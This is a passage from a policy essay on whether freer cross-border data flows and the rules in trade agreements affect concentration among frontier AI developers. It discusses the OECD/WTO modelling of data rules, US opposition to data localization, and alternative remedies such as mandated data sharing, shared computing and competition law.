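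Letting data move freely could increase the advantage of companies that already operate in many countries. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that the dominant technology companies draw their power from combining data across several markets, not from any single dataset. If data could cross borders freely, they could combine it across countries too. Suppose a leading chatbot has 10 million users in each of 50 countries, and a national rival has 40 million users in one. If conversations had to stay in the country where they took place, and developers could train on only one country's data at a time, the rival would have the largest usable collection. If the data could move freely, the leader could train on conversations from 500 million people, more than 12 times as many as the rival.

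Real laws are much looser than those in the example, and a large company can often train on separate collections without moving them. The example still suggests why removing restrictions may not help smaller firms. The smaller firms most likely to benefit are specialists that depend on scarce records, such as a medical AI company that could combine scans from hospitals in five countries without renting machines in each. It would sell useful products but be no closer to training a frontier model.

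### What the OECD and WTO modelled

The best-known estimates of what freer data flows are worth come from Andrenelli and colleagues' report for the OECD and the World Trade Organization. They built their model in three steps:

1. They asked companies how data rules affected their costs and sales. The online questionnaire ran in May and June 2022 and drew 85 full responses from 32 economies.
2. They estimated how restrictions on digital services affect exports, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance apart.
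3. They entered the results in the WTO's model of the world economy, which uses 2017 data, and changed the rules to see how output and trade responded.

Data rules affect the modelled economy in three ways. They make exporting more expensive, they can make customers trust foreign suppliers more and so buy more from them, and local storage rules raise the cost of managing data. Andrenelli and colleagues got the following results for rules on transfers:

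| Rules in every country | Trade costs | Customers' willingness to pay | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer rules | −2.31% | −3.35% | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Open transfers with safeguards | −1.54% | +1.50% | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| New restrictions between rival blocs | +1.40% | −0.79% | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Full data autarky | +6.90% | −3.46% | −8.45% | −4.53% |

By these estimates, removing all the rules would make the world poorer, because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings. That result depends heavily on how companies answered the questionnaire. They expected open safeguards to raise their data management costs by 9.5% and their sales by 13.5%, and the researchers used answers like these to convert changes in trade costs into changes in trust. About a third of the companies said they didn't know the effects. If the rest overestimated how much customers care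 about safeguards, the estimates overstate the harm of removing the rules.

Removing only existing localization measures would raise world GDP by 0.18% and exports by 0.26%. Low-income economies would gain over 1% of GDP. The global gain is small partly because many current measures cover only a few industries, and partly because companies spend little on storing data. Companies asked about stricter rules estimated that compulsory local storage would raise their data management costs by 16%, or by about 55% if combined with a ban on transfers. Eight per cent said the combination would keep them out of some markets.

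None of these figures measures who builds frontier models. If every AI company's sales rose by 1.77%, their market shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would not change. Freer trade could also raise output by increasing concentration. In the type of trade model that Andrenelli and colleagues used, only the most productive companies can afford to export, so lower trade costs tend to shift sales to them from weaker local firms.

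A simple calculation gives an idea of how many developers a larger market could support. Suppose customers spend S on frontier AI each year, developers keep a share m of that after running costs, and each must spend F a year on research and training. If they divide the market equally, the number that can break even is

n = mS/F

With sales of $100 billion, a margin of one half and fixed costs of $10 billion, the market supports five developers. If freer data flows raised sales by 1.8% and cut fixed costs by 2%, the number would rise to 5.2, which still leaves no room for a sixth. The 2% cut is roughly the highest estimate of compliance costs as a share of the cost of a training run.

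Even that small gain might disappear. The economist John Sutton observed that when companies compete by spending on quality, a bigger market may increase how much each one spends instead of how many companies compete. AI developers seem to behave this way. If each spent 4% more on training, that would cancel the gain.

Andrenelli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out scale economies and network effects, which some economists think could make restrictive industrial policy work. These are also among the main reasons to expect concentration in AI. The model therefore can't show whether protecting a domestic developer would bring benefits later, or whether opening a market would strengthen a foreign leader.

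### The American case against localization

The US government presents data localization as harmful to everyone who uses digital services. On 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable instructing diplomats to oppose it, according to Reuters' *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Rubio argued that localization laws interrupt data flows, raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and give governments powers they can use for censorship. He also criticized the GDPR as unnecessarily burdensome and accused China of attaching restrictive data policies to attractive infrastructure projects to gain influence and access to other countries' data.

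Some evidence supports the claims about cost and limited services. European firms paid more for data after the GDPR, and Indian customers who need local processing can buy only some of OpenAI's services. But American suppliers have responded to localization by installing chips in the countries concerned, so the limits on services may be temporary where the market is large enough.

The US government has a commercial interest in this argument, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and can serve foreign customers most cheaply when they can choose where to process each request. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert who once helped oversee the Netherlands' intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous US administration had tried to woo European customers, while this one demands that Europeans disregard their own privacy rules.

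The United States restricts exports of its own citizens' data as well. Since 8 April 2025, a Justice Department rule has stopped companies from selling sensitive personal data in bulk to China, Russia and several other named countries, or to businesses under their control. The threshold for "bulk" is 100 people for human genomes and 10,000 for health or financial records. The executive order behind the rule referred to the strategic advantage these countries could gain from the data. Since 2015, defence contractors have also had to keep any government data they hold in the cloud on servers in American territory.

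The American ban is aimed at a few adversaries and leaves most trade alone, so officials can argue that it differs from a general localization law. But governments elsewhere also cite foreign surveillance to justify keeping data at home, and some of them are worried about surveillance by the United States. The bulk-data rule itself probably has little effect on who builds frontier models, because it stops a Chinese developer from buying American hospital records but not from copying public web pages.

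### What trade agreements allow governments to do

Rangel, Vipra and Wallach object to trade agreements that ban restrictions on data flows, because a government bound by one may be unable to tax data, protect privacy or regulate AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, published their paper in May 2026 without adopting their views. Rangel and Wallach work at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. Vipra and Korinek wrote the 2023 paper on natural monopoly.

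The strictness of the clauses varies, as Rangel and colleagues show by comparing three agreements:

| Agreement | Data transfers | Local computing | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Mexico and Canada (2019) | Governments may not prohibit or restrict transfers made for business | Governments may not require it | For transfers, if a measure is necessary and no stricter than its aim requires |
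| Mercosur, a South American trade bloc (2021) | Governments must allow transfers made for business | Governments may not require it | For any legitimate public aim, without a test of necessity |
| EU and New Zealand (2022) | Free of localization rules, but only between the two sides | Governments may not require it | Each side may adopt the privacy rules it considers appropriate |

Rangel and colleagues' argument centres on the word "restrict" in the North American agreement. Trade tribunals have interpreted a restriction as anything with a limiting effect, so a law could break the agreement without banning any transfers. They suggest that a company might persuade its government to challenge a tax on selling personal data, or an order to delete a model trained on data the developer obtained unlawfully. The defending government would then have to rely on the exception. Rangel and colleagues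 calculate that governments using similar wording at the WTO have failed in 46 of 48 attempts.

This is a prediction about how tribunals would treat data laws, and the WTO cases cover many other kinds of trade. But it does explain why the United States has become more cautious about binding itself. In 2023 it stopped supporting such clauses in a WTO agreement on electronic commerce. Its recent deals with Malaysia and Cambodia require those countries to let data flow to the United States but do not require the United States to do the same in return.

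Free-flow clauses would affect concentration most if they stopped governments from making large companies share data with their rivals. Rangel and colleagues think they could, and note that the US Chamber of Commerce has already criticized the EU's Data Act, which includes sharing duties, as a restriction on data flows. Banning local storage requirements would probably change little at the frontier, but if tribunals also struck down data-sharing duties, governments would lose one of the few data rules designed to help smaller developers.

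### Other ways to reduce concentration

Several alternatives to localization would address particular causes of concentration:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of privacy rules | Compliance costs in many countries | Provides no data or computing power |
| Mandated access to data | Large companies' exclusive data | Risks to privacy and to investment in collecting data |
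| Public datasets | The cost of obtaining data | The leaders can use them too |
| Shared computing | The cost of training | Needs constant, expensive renewal |
| Competition law | Mergers, exclusive deals and control of cloud services | Doesn't make training cheaper |

Mutual recognition lets one approval count in several countries. Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which the United States, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and others set up in 2022, an approved body certifies that a company's privacy practices meet a common standard. Replacing several national procedures with one certificate would help small companies most, because compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. But the certificate doesn't override national law, the EU doesn't accept it in place of its own adequacy decisions, and China, Russia and India don't take part.

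Mandated access could do more, because it moves data between companies. In September 2025 an American court ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Europe's payment rules let customers tell their banks to share account data with other financial companies. India's draft framework would instead use voluntary contracts to let developers train on private records.

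Access to data helps smaller developers catch up only if the leaders don't get it too. The EU's Data Act takes this into account. People who own connected devices can have the data from those devices sent to another company, but not to one that the EU has designated a "gatekeeper", such as Google or Amazon.

Abbott objects that companies will collect and clean less data if they have to share the results, and that courts are poorly suited to set the terms of sharing. In *Why Data Should Be Shared*, Mayer-Schönberger (2025) sees a greater danger in letting companies keep data to themselves, because dominant companies often stop innovating and focus on protecting their market share. Whether to require sharing may depend on how the company got the data. Google would probably keep collecting search queries, since they accumulate as people use its service, but a company that pays doctors to label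 scans might stop if it had to give the labels away.

An article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, proposes a statutory licence that would let any developer use copyrighted works on terms set by law. A leading developer can afford to negotiate with hundreds of publishers, but a start-up may not be able to. The benefit to small companies would depend on the price, and a flat fee would burden them more than a percentage of revenue.

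Developers can use public datasets without negotiating. Volunteers assembled The Pile, a large collection of text, and LAION, a collection of captioned images. Smaller groups used both to train early open models. Public datasets help newcomers get started, but they don't close the gap with leading developers, who can download them too.

Shared computing addresses the largest cost. Marty and Warin compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries pay for equipment that none would build alone. Europe already has shared supercomputers, but many of its older machines suit scientific simulations better than AI training. A new facility would also become outdated quickly. If the cost of a frontier run rises 2.5-fold a year, within the range Marty and Warin cite, a machine that could complete one today could complete 40% of one next year and 16% the year after.

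The countries would also have to decide who could use the machine. If 100 research teams shared it equally, each would have 1% of the computing power needed to train a frontier model, which is enough for valuable research but not for a frontier model. To compete with the leading developers, the governments would have to give most of the machine's capacity to one or two projects and keep paying for upgrades. That would be politically difficult, since each country would want its own researchers to benefit.

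Competition law can protect developers that already have the money to compete. Authorities can block a merger or stop a cloud company from denying chips to a rival. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected. Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that a competitive market would also help the United States keep its lead in AI. Abbott would act only on evidence that a company is excluding rivals. Marty and Warin worry that the market may be too concentrated to reopen by the time such evidence appears.

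Vipra and Korinek would go further and regulate the most advanced developers somewhat like electricity companies, with reasonable prices and equal access for customers. This would protect businesses that build on frontier models, but it would not increase the number of companies that can train them. A more modest step is to make it easier to change cloud suppliers. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act is due to stop cloud companies from charging customers to move their data to a competitor. A European developer could then leave Amazon more cheaply, but would still have few other places to rent enough chips.
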